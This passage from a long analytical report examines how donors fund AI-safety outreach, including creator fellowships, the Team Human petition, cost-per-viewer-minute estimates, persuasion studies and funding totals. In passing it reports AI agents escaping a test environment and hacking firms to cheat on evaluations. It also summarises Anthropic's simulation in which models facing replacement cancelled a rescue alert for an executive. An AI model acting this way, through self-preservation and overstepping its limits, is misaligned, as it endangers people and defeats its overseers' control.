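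a16z's programme suggests that Andreessen has no general objection to wealthy backers training creators to shape opinion about technology. It does not answer his point about undisclosed donors, because the firm puts its name on the programme and its commercial motive is obvious. An a16z fellow who later praises one of the firm's companies should disclose the connection, for the same reason that a Lighthaven resident should disclose theirs.

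### Free advice to a French YouTuber

Some creators receive advice as well as money and housing. The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French AI safety organisation, gave the YouTuber Ego about 20 hours of free advice on a video that passed 4 million views within months. According to CeSIA's *Scaling AI safety awareness via content creators*, its staff checked facts, improved the arguments and suggested angles. CeSIA wanted $18,000 to $36,000 to employ someone to do this work for three to six months, and planned to approach creators itself.

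The advice affected tone as well as accuracy. CeSIA says it steered Ego's video away from a message that would have been too gloomy and might have left viewers feeling helpless. It also spent about 10 hours advising IA Mania, a smaller channel whose earlier videos had been more enthusiastic about rapid AI progress, and was "quite satisfied" with the result. In Ego's case, the advice made the video less frightening, which is the opposite of what critics of AI safety funding usually allege, but an outside advocacy group still influenced the tone of a popular video.

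CeSIA itself writes that substantial expert help creates a "material connection", the term American advertising rules use for a tie that an endorser must disclose. It judges the risk minimal, partly because the help is free and partly because the YouTubers have mentioned CeSIA in their video descriptions.

The first reason is mistaken because the Federal Trade Commission's guides count free goods as a tie. The guides probably don't cover a video about AI risk, though. The second reason is better, but many viewers never open a video's description.

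Calling such a video sponsored would be wrong, and disclosing every conversation with an expert would be impractical. Audiences expect science presenters to consult researchers, and a presenter who asks a physicist to check an equation does not need to say so. CeSIA's help went further, because it suggested angles and influenced the tone, and it had a view about what the public should believe. Viewers could use that information to judge the argument, whether or not anyone was paid. Ego could have said in one sentence that CeSIA campaigns on the dangers of AI and helped with the script.

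## Creator campaigns: the Center for AI Safety and Team Human

Sabine Hossenfelder, a German theoretical physicist with a large YouTube channel, has described an offer of money for a fixed script, which would have left her far less freedom than free advice she could ignore. Her video about it, *I Was Offered Money to Tell You AI Will Kill Us*, came out on 5 September 2026. About a month later, the Center for AI Safety, the San Francisco nonprofit that published the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, launched Team Human, a petition for a worldwide slowdown in AI development. Some of the biggest channels on YouTube have signed it. There is no sign that Team Human paid anyone to sign, although people who suspect that AI safety groups buy creators' opinions may think Hossenfelder's offer explains the signatures.

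### The offer to Hossenfelder

According to Huxiu's summary of the video, a lobbying organisation that would not reveal its funders offered Hossenfelder a high fee to warn that AI was about to destroy humanity. The organisation had already written the script, which set out the papers she would cite, the warnings she would repeat and how frightened she should look. She could have changed very little of it, and she declined the offer.

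Huxiu does not name the organisation, state the fee or include a reply from the other side. Its translation of the video's title, roughly "Someone paid me to tell you AI will kill us", could mislead readers who stop before her refusal.

The description could equally fit ControlAI, which lobbies, pays creators and does not name its donors, or an agency working for a secret client. But the only ControlAI script with a published history came about differently, since a writer at Rational Animations wrote it with ControlAI's founder.

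If Huxiu's account is accurate, the deal was closer to advertising than to an ordinary sponsorship. The organisation would have chosen nearly every word, and Hossenfelder would have supplied her face, voice and reputation as a sceptic. Viewers would not have learned from YouTube's paid-promotion label that someone else wrote the script.

The secret funder would have caused a separate problem, because Hossenfelder could not have disclosed a name she didn't know. Even if she had told viewers about the lobbying organisation, they could not have known whether the money came from a worried philanthropist or from a company with a commercial interest. Tofel advises newsrooms to name both the original donor and any intermediary. This advice suits creators too, but they could follow it only by turning down clients that won't identify their funders.

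Hossenfelder also claims that people pay for both alarming and optimistic messages about AI, and that most of these deals stay secret. The industry-backed group Build American AI does pay influencers for optimistic messages. Her claim about secrecy may be right, but one offer that she turned down cannot establish it. Huxiu goes further and concludes that much of the seemingly spontaneous anxiety online begins with someone funding it for a purpose, but her experience is very weak evidence for this.

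### The Center's search for amplifiers

The Center for AI Safety does technical research and advises policymakers, but it has also turned towards the public. When Josué Estrada became its chief operating officer, the center described a "renewed focus" on bringing more people into the discussion, including the general public. Its *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement* quotes Sherman's promise to make existential risk "part of everyday conversations" in homes across the country. He said people were building machines that could soon end all life on Earth, and that stopping this had to start with public understanding.

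In June 2026 the Center advertised for a social media and community manager, at $120,000 to $160,000 a year. Huxiu reports that the advertisement began with the claim that public awareness is the biggest single bottleneck in AI safety. The manager would turn research into posts, keep a publishing calendar and join discussions in the comments. To "build the amplifier network", as the Center put it, the manager would also recruit creators and clippers, who cut long videos into short ones, to keep spreading the Center's material.

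The duties Huxiu lists for the job are writing posts, answering comments and getting others to share them, which many companies and charities employ people to do. They do not include paying creators. But Huxiu treats the job as part of an industrial operation, with clips prepared at different emotional intensities and someone ready to start the discussion in the comments.

The word "amplifier" still suggests spreading a message without changing it. Viewers may also be unable to tell which organisation a clip came from after it has passed through several accounts, even if nobody paid to spread it.

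The Center has also worked with a programme that pays creators. The organisers of an affiliate scheme, apparently the one Singh proposed in 2025, reported on Manifund that they had partnered with the Center, ControlAI and the research group Apart Research "to distribute their topics". They were pursuing more than 100 other creators but could not afford market rates. The Center may have contributed money or only ideas. Either way, a creator paid to cover a topic the Center supplied should tell viewers about both the fee and the Center.

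This scheme is very unlikely to be the source of Hossenfelder's offer. It was meant for creators with 10,000 to 100,000 followers, far fewer than she has, and Singh had proposed paying no more than $400 a video.

### What Team Human asks for

The Center for AI Safety launched Team Human and two other initiatives, one of them for the music industry, within about a week in early October (Center for AI Safety, 2026).

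The campaign's website, Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, has a two-sentence petition. The petition states that AI is advancing faster than people's ability to control it and calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements".

The plan that accompanies the petition is more demanding. Governments would track and guard the specialised chips that advanced AI needs, much as they do the ingredients of nuclear weapons, and could restrict how and when companies build new systems. The United States, China and other major countries would slow down together under a watchdog like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The plan also endorses an earlier call not to build smarter-than-human AI until scientists agree it is safe and the public accepts it.

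A creator could sign the petition in good faith without having thought about chip tracking, so the signatures are better evidence of support for some kind of slowdown than for the whole plan.

The campaign is more open about extinction than the Future of Life Institute's television ads. Its long list of worries starts with fake content online, includes scams, undermined elections and children "shaped by algorithms no parent chose", and ends with extinction. Someone with no opinion about superintelligence will probably find a reason on the list to sign.

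Team Human reports that the heads of all four leading AI companies now publicly favour a slowdown. Critics such as fromjason.xyz, who suspect that warnings about extinction risk serve the AI industry, can point to this. An agreement that froze the industry might well protect the companies already in front, although Miotti argued that a ban on smarter-than-human AI would also hurt them.

Team Human says that a company that slows down alone falls behind, and that this is why more than 1,300 of the companies' employees have asked for government help. In the *Washington Post* report that The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, said that helping AI companies is not why safety advocates raise the alarm. But he saw a real risk that many advocates were "too cozy" with the companies to propose measures that would badly hurt them.

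People sign by giving their name, email address, country and postal code. The campaign uses the postal code to send the signature to the signer's representative. The Center also planned to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels in the autumn.

Team Human argues that governments won't act until they see how much the public cares. It cites a poll in which 68% backed a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. A petition can also show legislators that particular constituents cared enough to act, but it can't replace a poll because the followers of a few dozen YouTube channels don't represent voters as a whole.

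Some lawmakers may also see the petition as coming from one side of a funded dispute. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI & Digital Policy, told *The Washington Post* that money for the opposing camps has polarised the field. She said policymakers now see AI safety as something to embrace or resist, but that the technology's effects on civil rights need more attention.

### The creators and their reasons

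Team Human claims the support of creators with more than 300 million subscribers. The claim is credible, since the 21 largest channels on its list have about 276 million combined. Mark Rober, a former NASA engineer who makes science and engineering videos, has 83.1 million, and Kurzgesagt, a German studio that makes animated science videos, has 25.6 million. The creators behind ControlAI's 14 videos had just over 20 million in total.

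The channels have far fewer than 300 million individual subscribers, because someone who subscribes to five of them is counted five times. Subscribing to a channel is also not an endorsement of the campaign. Several of the channels, including Preston and Fun Squad, appeal largely to children, who are worse than adults at recognising persuasion, and the sign-up form has no age field.

Three of the creators published quite different reasons for signing the petition. Lindsay Nikole signed to protect the environment and worries about critical thinking and creativity. Jenny Hoyos wants to fight misinformation made with AI. Of the three, only Joseph's Machines, a channel about elaborate contraptions, gives a reason that closely matches the petition. The channel cites a July 2026 incident in which AI models escaped a test environment and hacked a real company to cheat on an evaluation.

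This variety suggests that the creators chose their own reasons. An organisation that dictated scripts, like the one Hossenfelder described, would be unlikely to ask someone who signed a petition about losing control of AI to talk about the environment. The variety also means that lawmakers should not treat the creators, let alone their 300 million subscribers, as a bloc that fears extinction.

The campaign's website calls the movement "led by your favorite creators", whereas the Center says it launched an initiative to mobilise creators. The website's wording is fair if the creators helped to plan the campaign, but gives them too much credit if they only signed. An organisation that presents its own campaign as someone else's idea is moving towards astroturfing, but Team Human stops well short of that because the sign-up form names the Center and links to its site.

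### The question of payment

The petition, the plan and the creators' stated reasons do not mention payment for signing or for making a related video, or explain who covers the campaign's costs. This omission does not rule out a secret payment, but it is not evidence of one. A claim that the Center bought the signatures would need better support, such as a contract or an account from a creator who received an offer. Hossenfelder's video does not provide it, because she described an unnamed organisation that wanted a scripted warning.

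An approach from an AI safety group doesn't guarantee a creator's public support, either. *The Washington Post* reported in April that AI safety advocates had been approaching creators including the hosts of Veritasium, a science channel with more than 20 million subscribers. Veritasium isn't on Team Human's list, where it would be one of the four largest channels.

YouTube restricts paid political promotions in the European Union, which gives the campaign a practical reason to prefer volunteers. A creator who declared a payment for promoting a petition to lawmakers in Brussels could lose the video's EU audience, so paid creators also have a strong reason not to disclose the payment.

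### Kurzgesagt's grants and what followers need to know

Kurzgesagt's past grants from Open Philanthropy complicate its position. Open Philanthropy, an AI safety donor that later became Coefficient Giving, has also funded the Center for AI Safety. Its *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* publicly invites applications for documentaries, podcasts and YouTube videos, and lists an online group for creators and science communicators as a possible project to fund.

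These grants do not make Kurzgesagt's signature paid speech. Donors look for people who already share their concerns, so a studio's agreement with a donor may be the reason for a grant rather than its result. But a studio that hopes for more money has some reason to stay on good terms with the donor, and viewers who don't know about the grants cannot take that into account. If Kurzgesagt promotes the petition in a video, it could include a sentence saying that it has received money from a donor that also funded the organisers, and whether that support continues.

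Paid speech needs much fuller disclosure because the audience may not be hearing the speaker's own opinion, as with Hank Green's SciShow episode for ControlAI. Viewers of such a video need to know who paid for it, what the payer campaigns for and who controlled the script. It would also help them to know whether the presenter believes what the script says.

An unpaid creator who signs Team Human and has no tie to its donors needs to disclose less. Followers should be told that the Center for AI Safety runs the campaign and that the plan goes further than the petition. Otherwise, they might assume that the creator started the campaign. The creator doesn't need to list the Center's donors, just as someone who recommends a charity doesn't need to list its finances, but the Center should make its donor information easy to find.

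A dispute from the previous month suggests that unpaid creators would also do well to say they are unpaid. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a young researcher, announced that he was leaving Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of gambling with everyone's lives. His post drew more than 100 million views, and Elon Musk called it a "psyop". Huxiu, citing CNN, reports that Coxon had worked on the wording with friends and arranged for people to share the post early. Huxiu adds that nobody produced evidence that proved a plot.

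Some observers took this much organisation as a sign of manipulation, though people often ask friends for help with a difficult statement. Team Human will attract more suspicion than Coxon did because it has a professional nonprofit behind it and far more famous supporters. A creator who received nothing can answer much of that suspicion by saying so in the video.

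## Whether outreach is worth funding: the viewer-minute estimate

Donors who pay for sponsored videos, residencies and petitions assume that public attention to AI risk is worth buying. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025), Marcus Abramovitch tried to calculate how much attention a dollar buys. Mox used a similar figure, about 120 viewer minutes per dollar, to promote the creator fellowship it was planning before Frame.

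Abramovitch, who helps choose which projects Manifund supports, did the research with Austin Chen of Manifund. They wanted to do for AI safety what the charity evaluator GiveWell does for global health, where researchers can compare very different charities by the years of healthy life each saves per dollar. They began with YouTube because view counts are public.

### How the estimate works

Abramovitch's unit is the quality-adjusted viewer minute. The formula is:

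views × video length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment

Abramovitch estimated the total time people spent watching by multiplying each video's views, its length and the average share watched. He took views and lengths from YouTube and assumed an average share of 33% unless the creator sent him better data. He then applied three weights.

| Weight | What it measures | What scores 1 | Usual range |
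|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | How much influence or potential the viewers have | A random sample of the world's population | 0.1 to 100, mostly 1 to 10 |
| Fidelity | How important the message is and how well it comes across | An average video by Robert Miles, a veteran AI safety YouTuber | 0.01 to 10 |
| Alignment | How close the message is to the one the donor prefers | Exactly the donor's message | −1 to 1 |

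An audience of only the American president could score a billion. A donor who wants a pause would give a negative alignment score to a video calling for faster AI development.

Finally, he divided the total by the channel's costs. He counted a market salary for unpaid creators as a cost and subtracted any income from advertising and sponsors.

By this method, good AI safety channels produce 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. Drew Spartz's channel, AI Species, and the podcast Cognitive Revolution were among the best, and both earn their own revenue. A creator who posts clips on TikTok produced only 18 per dollar.

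Abramovitch compared these results with other ways to buy attention. Paying people the world's average wage, about $6 an hour, to watch videos would buy 10 minutes per dollar. Advertising on YouTube buys about 8 minutes. A 30-second advertisement during the 2025 Super Bowl also bought about 8. He tripled that figure to 24 because the viewers were mainly American.

Most of these comparisons overstate the channels' advantage because they compare weighted minutes with unweighted ones. Miles's channel had about 31.6 million viewer minutes for an estimated $1 million, or 32 minutes per dollar. Abramovitch gave Miles's audience a weight of 12, which raises the figure to about 380 weighted minutes per dollar. Miles's channel got about four times as many minutes per dollar as the Super Bowl without weights, and 16 times as many with them.

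Abramovitch set that weight high because nearly everyone he asked named Miles first, and a few people said they worked in AI safety partly because of Miles's videos. These answers are a good reason to value Miles's audience, but they can't establish whether the weight should be 12, 4 or 40.

Some of the data were also wrong or disputed. The TikTok creator replied that Abramovitch had underestimated his viewing time by a factor of ten and had counted $24,000 in costs instead of $8,000. With both changes, his score rose from 18 to 389. If the higher cost is right because unpaid work has value, the corrected viewing time would still give a score of about 130. The creator also said that Abramovitch had credited the Future of Life Institute's podcast with the 17 million views of the institute's whole channel, when the podcast itself had about 1 million.

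The researchers had an interest in a favourable answer. Chen writes in the introduction that videos are among Manifund's most popular projects and that Manifund might do more of them, for example through a creator fellowship at Mox. But the researchers disclosed this at the start, published their spreadsheet and invited readers to insert their own weights. Abramovitch also wrote that the results should not cause large changes in funding. Mox was less cautious when it advertised the fellowship as "an opportunity for attention arbitrage" based on a single unweighted average.

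### What $100,000 a month would buy

The Future of Life Institute's planned budget for its accelerator is $100,000 a month. At 120 viewer minutes per dollar, that would buy 12 million viewer minutes a month, compared with about 800,000 minutes if spent on YouTube advertising.

That total depends on how much the minutes are worth and how many of them the money caused. Some people would have watched anyway, because the creator would have made the video without a grant or because they would have found a similar one elsewhere. The table shows the result in millions of quality-adjusted minutes. Abramovitch gave the TikTok creator's YouTube channel a combined weight of 0.2 and Miles's channel a combined weight of 12.

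| Combined weight | Nobody would have watched anyway | Half would have | Nine in ten would have |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 12 | 6 | 1.2 |
| 12 | 144 | 72 | 14.4 |

The highest figure in the table is 600 times the lowest, although the budget and the price per minute are the same in every cell. No cell is absurd. A grant to an unknown creator with an unusual audience might belong near the top left, and a fee to a famous channel that already covers AI might belong further to the right.

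Abramovitch also acknowledges that he measured average results, whereas a donor needs to know the effect of the next dollar. Established channels look efficient partly because a list of well-known channels leaves out creators who took a grant and found no audience. A donor should therefore expect a lower return than the average from a new fellowship. However, Abramovitch counted only views so far, and a good video can attract viewers for years at no further cost.

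### The value of a view

Some people who advise AI safety creators treat a creator's impact as the number of views multiplied by the impact of each view. They think a view matters only if the viewer goes on to do something useful, such as donating, voting differently or changing careers. Funders can easily see the number of views, but they know very little about the impact of each one.

Abramovitch's audience and fidelity weights are in effect guesses about impact per view. Emails to politicians are a rare way to measure part of that impact. A video by the channel Siliconversations, which urged viewers throughout to use ControlAI's email tool, led to more than 2,000 emails from about 80,000 views, or about one for every 40. ControlAI's collaboration with Rational Animations had about 1.4 million views but apparently led to far fewer emails. A donor who counted only viewing time would probably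 have preferred the Rational Animations video.

Emails are an imperfect measure too. ControlAI's British campaign needed more than 10,000 emails to win over an estimated five to ten parliamentarians directly, and a video that leads one talented student into AI safety research might matter more than those emails or the support they won. Paying per email would also encourage creators to ask viewers for whatever action is easiest.

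Even people who make the videos are very uncertain how much each view is worth. 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit that runs the channel AI in Context, thinks an hour of watching could be worth anywhere from 1/3 to 1/300 as much as an hour spent reading its website. It still considers its videos worth their cost at the low end, because they reach so many people so cheaply.

### Experiments on changing minds

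The studies that bear most directly on extinction messages are small, and people who want the messages to work carried out several of them.

Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, ran a pilot in which 100 Americans each read one of four short texts. Twenty were friends and relatives, and the other 80 came from Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. After about three minutes of reading, 79% said the text had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. Of the roughly 25 people who read an article on superintelligence, 52%, or about 13, said they had become moderately or much more concerned.

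The pilot's design cannot support Wilson's claim of a definitive finding that outreach can change minds. There was no control group, and participants judged their own change of mind right after reading a text whose purpose was obvious. Many of them, especially the relatives, would have guessed which answer the researcher hoped for. Wilson also cites Cohen's f as evidence that the texts had a moderate effect, but in this analysis that statistic measures how much responses differed between the four texts, and those differences could have been due to chance.

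*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares answers to the same questions before and after an event at Harvard, so it doesn't rely on people's memory of what they used to think. Soares spoke for 13 minutes about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes. Around 180 people came, and 89 could be matched across both surveys.

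The median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. People chose among seven broad ranges, so a small shift in answers near the middle could move the median a long way. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer.

Prior knowledge made a large difference. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Of the ten who considered themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Kestin and Soares conclude that events like this can persuade newcomers. They are probably right, but we would also expect these results if newcomers had heard one side's best case and experts already knew the replies.

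Unlike someone who scrolls past a video on TikTok, the audience had chosen to hear a talk with an alarming title. Its starting estimate was ten times the 5% median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Kestin and Soares, like Wilson, had no control group and did not follow up with participants.

The best causal evidence comes from Hoes and Gilardi's much larger experiments, which compared groups that had read different headlines about AI. They show that short messages can change people's survey answers soon afterwards, but it is much less clear whether the change lasts or affects how people vote.

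The Future of Life Institute has a good opportunity to test whether its advertisements change public opinion. The campaign began in only five states, so a pollster could compare opinion there with opinion in similar states where the advertisements did not run.

### Extinction against other worries

The Seismic Foundation believes in public outreach but advises campaigners not to talk about extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for the foundation, wrote 18 messages on six themes and tested them on 1,063 Americans for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last.

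This method forces people to choose between messages, which is better than asking them to rate each one separately. But it gives only relative results, so a message can come last and still persuade many people. The experiment also did not measure whether anyone later signed a petition.

Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result by saying that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate how fast exponential growth can be, and find it hard to relate to a danger that nobody has experienced. Other psychological research supports each of these explanations, but the message test didn't examine any of them. Respondents may simply have found job losses more likely.

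The foundation's June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries adds some detail to its finding that extinction ranks lowest. Around 60% were worried about people losing control of AI, about the same as for relationships (60%) and jobs (57%). But when asked about important problems in general, people ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment. Many people evidently worry about AI without thinking it deserves much of politicians' time.

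By autumn 2026, American polls were finding widespread fear of extinction itself. In September, 63% of Americans feared that AI could end humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). At the end of that month, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival. It found much more worry about people using AI to harm others, which fits the Seismic Foundation's ranking.

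These polls can't show that donors' money changed anyone's mind. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), published the same week as Common Dreams' report, notes that the poll followed warnings from industry figures. Jacob Coxon's post about leaving Anthropic, which had appeared eight days earlier, drew more than 100 million views, compared with about 7 million for everything Frame's first fellows published. AI had also improved quickly, which gave people a reason to worry even if they hadn't seen any videos.

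### The case for paying

These polls weaken Miotti's argument that the public has a "massive awareness gap". Since 73% of Americans already say they are concerned, telling them about the danger again may add little. Supporters can still argue that people don't understand the danger well or give it enough priority, and a long video can do more to change that than a headline.

The more persuasive argument is that public pressure can make it politically risky for legislators to side with AI companies, even if safety groups never match the companies' spending. Trippenbach and colleagues point to research suggesting that when voters don't care much about an issue, officials and organised interests largely determine what happens. That favours AI companies, which have plenty of lobbyists and can fund super PACs.

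Trippenbach and colleagues also cite campaigns on civil rights, climate and guns that moved an issue up the political agenda, as well as *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war. These examples show that mass persuasion can work, but they are mostly successes. A donor would need to know how many similar campaigns failed and what they cost.

The argument also doesn't show that donors should move money away from quieter work. Some grantmakers credit that work with export controls and companies' safety policies, and ControlAI won over about half of the British parliamentarians its staff briefed. Public concern and private briefings may also depend on each other, since a legislator who gets a hundred letters about AI has more reason to accept a meeting.

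### Polarisation and other objections

Merve Hickok of the Center for AI & Digital Policy thinks money for the opposing camps has already done political damage by polarising the field. In the report The Philadelphia Inquirer published, she said the division undermines policy, and cited the Trump administration as an example of policymakers who push back against AI safety.

American opinion has changed in a way that fits her concern. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals with this worry rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Outreach may have contributed, but so may the administration's support for the industry, which gives liberals a partisan reason to distrust AI.

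Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute reasonably replies that Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck, Ralph Nader and Bernie Sanders agree on this issue and recently endorsed a shared declaration of AI policy priorities. Their alliance makes it harder for either party to dismiss the cause as the other's, though it doesn't guarantee that voters will agree. Hickok's criticism also covers the industry's money, and safety groups could not end the polarisation by stopping their outreach while the companies kept spending.

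Hickok also wants more attention to AI's effects on civil rights, which is close to the common complaint that talk of extinction crowds out present harms. Hoes and Gilardi found no such effect on their readers, who remained much more worried about problems such as bias and job losses than about extinction (University of Zurich, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*). The complaint is more plausible about budgets, because a dollar spent on a video about superintelligence can't also fund a lawsuit over a biased hiring system.

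Outreach could also provoke a backlash. After the attack on Sam Altman's home, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers". Lehane has an interest in discrediting OpenAI's critics, and a peaceful campaign is not responsible for everyone who shares its fears. Still, a campaign that tells millions of viewers that a few companies may kill them will probably reach a few unstable people. Campaigners lose almost nothing by rejecting violence clearly and repeatedly.

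If campaigners follow the Seismic Foundation's advice and talk about jobs and children instead, they may avoid some of these problems but win support for the wrong policy. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. A voter who has seen only advertisements about jobs and children might support safety tests but oppose the ban on superintelligence that some of the advertisers want.

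The last objection is that competing for attention makes messages less accurate. Scientists disagree about extinction risk, and Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers suggests they are not concerned about it. A careful producer would mention this disagreement in a video, but expert uncertainty rarely attracts clicks.

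### From "blackmail" to "murder"

The contest rewards alarming titles. After Drew Spartz retitled a video from "blackmail" to "murder", it reached 10 million views. Spartz has since moved towards stories about how superhuman AI could take over. He told the creators at Frame's closing event that such stories evoke "the most primal caveman emotion".

The murder detail comes from Anthropic's 2025 research on "agentic misalignment", its term for AI models deliberately acting against the organisation using them. In one simulation, a fictional executive who planned to replace the model was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model could cancel the alert that would have brought help. Most of the models Anthropic tested cancelled it. Anthropic warned that the setup was extremely contrived, even more so than its blackmail test.

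"Murder" is a defensible description of what the models chose to do in the simulation, but putting it in the title turns an extreme side experiment into the main news. Viewers who stay for an explanation of the simulation may come away well informed. But many more people see a video's title than watch it, and those who see only the title could easily think that an AI had tried to kill someone.

Abramovitch's fidelity weight could penalise a title like this, but he gave each channel a single weight for all its videos. Suppose he had weighted each video separately, and that the original title would eventually have drawn 500,000 views. The new title drew 20 times as many, so a donor using the formula would still prefer it unless "murder" made each minute of viewing less than a twentieth as valuable.

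## Tracing the money: the $2.9 billion map and the charge of manufactured fear

Most Americans now tell pollsters they worry about AI threatening human survival, and some critics believe donors paid to create this worry. Much of the critics' evidence comes from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*. In October 2026 she published *Nearly $3 Billion: Mapping the Money Behind the AI Existential Risk Ecosystem*, which puts the field's total funding at $2.879 billion. Her figure shows how heavily the field depends on one philanthropy, but it is a poor measure of how much donors have spent on persuading the public, which is the amount the accusation depends on.

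### How Weiss-Blatt reaches $2.879 billion

About $2.034 billion of the total, or 71%, comes from Coefficient Giving. Other donors account for the remaining $845 million. Weiss-Blatt's total combines past grants, transfers, and projections for 2026. She left out another $868.4 million because it was uncertain or overlapped with other entries. Including it would have raised the total to about $3.75 billion.

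The total still combines past grants, which organisations have received and perhaps spent, with projections, which are only estimates. The projected money cannot explain what the public already believes, because it has not yet arrived.

Transfers can lead to double counting, because a dollar may go from a rich donor to a grantmaking fund, then to a nonprofit and then to a creator, and each may announce it. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, Longview Philanthropy moves most of its money by recommending grants to major donors but also runs its own funds. The research group FAR.AI announced more than $30 million in commitments for 2025 in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Its backers include Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so a careless researcher could count the same money once for FAR.AI and again for each donor. Weiss-Blatt's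 exclusions should reduce this problem, but they depend on her judgement about which entries overlap.

Her earlier totals show how much these choices matter. In a post copied into *Test Information Space*, a collection of bookmarks, she raised the total in one summary from $500 million to about $1.1 billion and in another from $883 million to about $1.5 billion. She had added Vitalik Buterin's $665 million gift to the Future of Life Institute, which more than doubled the smaller total. Very little of that gift had paid for messages to the public, and the institute's media and outreach spending in 2025 was less than 1% of it.

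### The share that pays for communication

Grant records seldom separate persuasion from other work, but they allow a rough estimate. Manifund lists five grants from Coefficient Giving to the Tarbell Center, worth $23.1 million, or 1.1% of the money Weiss-Blatt attributes to that philanthropy. Counting only the two best-documented grants, which total $3.7 million, would understate the share at about 0.2%.

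A broader estimate includes other donors and other kinds of outreach.

| Project | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Tarbell Center | $26 million | All grants on Manifund's list since 2022 |
| Protect What's Human | $8 million | The most the Future of Life Institute said it could spend |
| Future of Life Institute's media and outreach | $5.8 million | Reported spending in 2025 |
| Digital Media Accelerator | $1.2 million | One year's planned budget |
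| Plz Don't Kill Us | $800,000 | Reported fundraising target |
| ControlAI's 14 creator videos | $560,000 | Guess based on what BlueDot paid another channel |
| AI Narrative Project | $250,000 | Published grant |
| **Total** | **$42.6 million** | **About 1.5% of $2.879 billion** |

This total leaves out the Frame Fellowship, the Seismic Foundation, 80,000 Hours' videos, Kurzgesagt's grants and the Center for AI Safety's publicity work. It may also count some money twice, since the Future of Life Institute could have paid the accelerator's creators from its media budget. Still, the known budgets make it unlikely that communication accounts for even a tenth of Weiss-Blatt's total, because the missing projects would then have to cost about $245 million, nearly six times as much as everything in the table.

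Technical research gets much larger sums. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) describes a $36 million grant that supports Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. Epoch AI tracks AI progress, and its *Funders* lists five grants to the group from Coefficient Giving, worth $34.6 million in total. Together with FAR.AI's commitments, these grants come to about $100 million, more than twice the total in the table.

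Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists similar, smaller grants, including $1,557,000 for the research group Timaeus, $140,382 for training camps and $461,069 for Training for Good. The last grant covered operating costs and a fellowship in European technology policy. Training for Good also used to house the Tarbell fellowship for journalists, so the money for operating costs could have helped journalists as well as future policy staff.

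Research can also become communication after publication. Redwood investigated the breach in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and one of the YouTube channels that signed the Team Human petition cited what seems to be the same incident. Epoch AI's figures regularly appear in the news. If every finding that alarms people counts as outreach, the share is far above 1.5%. But that definition would class accurate research on any dangerous subject as propaganda, so it does little to show who tried to manufacture fear.

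### Sacks's argument

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency when he attacked what he calls the "Doomer Industrial Complex" in November 2025. He relied on Weiss-Blatt's earlier research, which traced more than $1 billion to a small circle of donors. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports his claim that "propaganda money" had reshaped the American debate. His argument has three premises:

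1. Donors linked to effective altruism have put a very large sum into warnings about AI.
2. The groups that receive the money work as a coordinated campaign.
3. The campaign caused Americans' distrust of AI.

Sacks concluded that the distrust is not organic.

The claim about the size of the funding is true of the whole field but doubtful for spending on persuasion. Most of the $1 billion paid for other things, and when Sacks made the argument, the Future of Life Institute had not begun its television campaign and neither residency had opened. He therefore cannot use the $1 billion to measure how hard anyone tried to frighten the public, though the small share spent on persuasion does not refute him, because a cheap campaign can still succeed.

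Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, says that global health and development has received much more money than AI for many years (*Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, AFP report in eNCA, 2026). This is a good reply to people who treat effective altruism as an AI lobby, but it doesn't show that the AI money is small.

### Whether the groups act together

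Concentrated funding is the critics' best evidence of coordination. Open Philanthropy alone supplies 71% of the money on Weiss-Blatt's map, and its grants reach people who report on AI, study it and advise politicians about it. Tani notes one such connection that *Politico* found in 2023: Open Philanthropy had "effectively created" the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which funded fellows working on AI in Democratic senators' offices.

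*The Data Center Fear Factory and the Money That Quietly Runs It*, from the partisan newsletter Amuse on X, argues that shared funding might matter even if every grant is public, because the public hears "one voice speaking through three microphones" when the same funders support a newsroom, a congressional office and the think tank that both quote.

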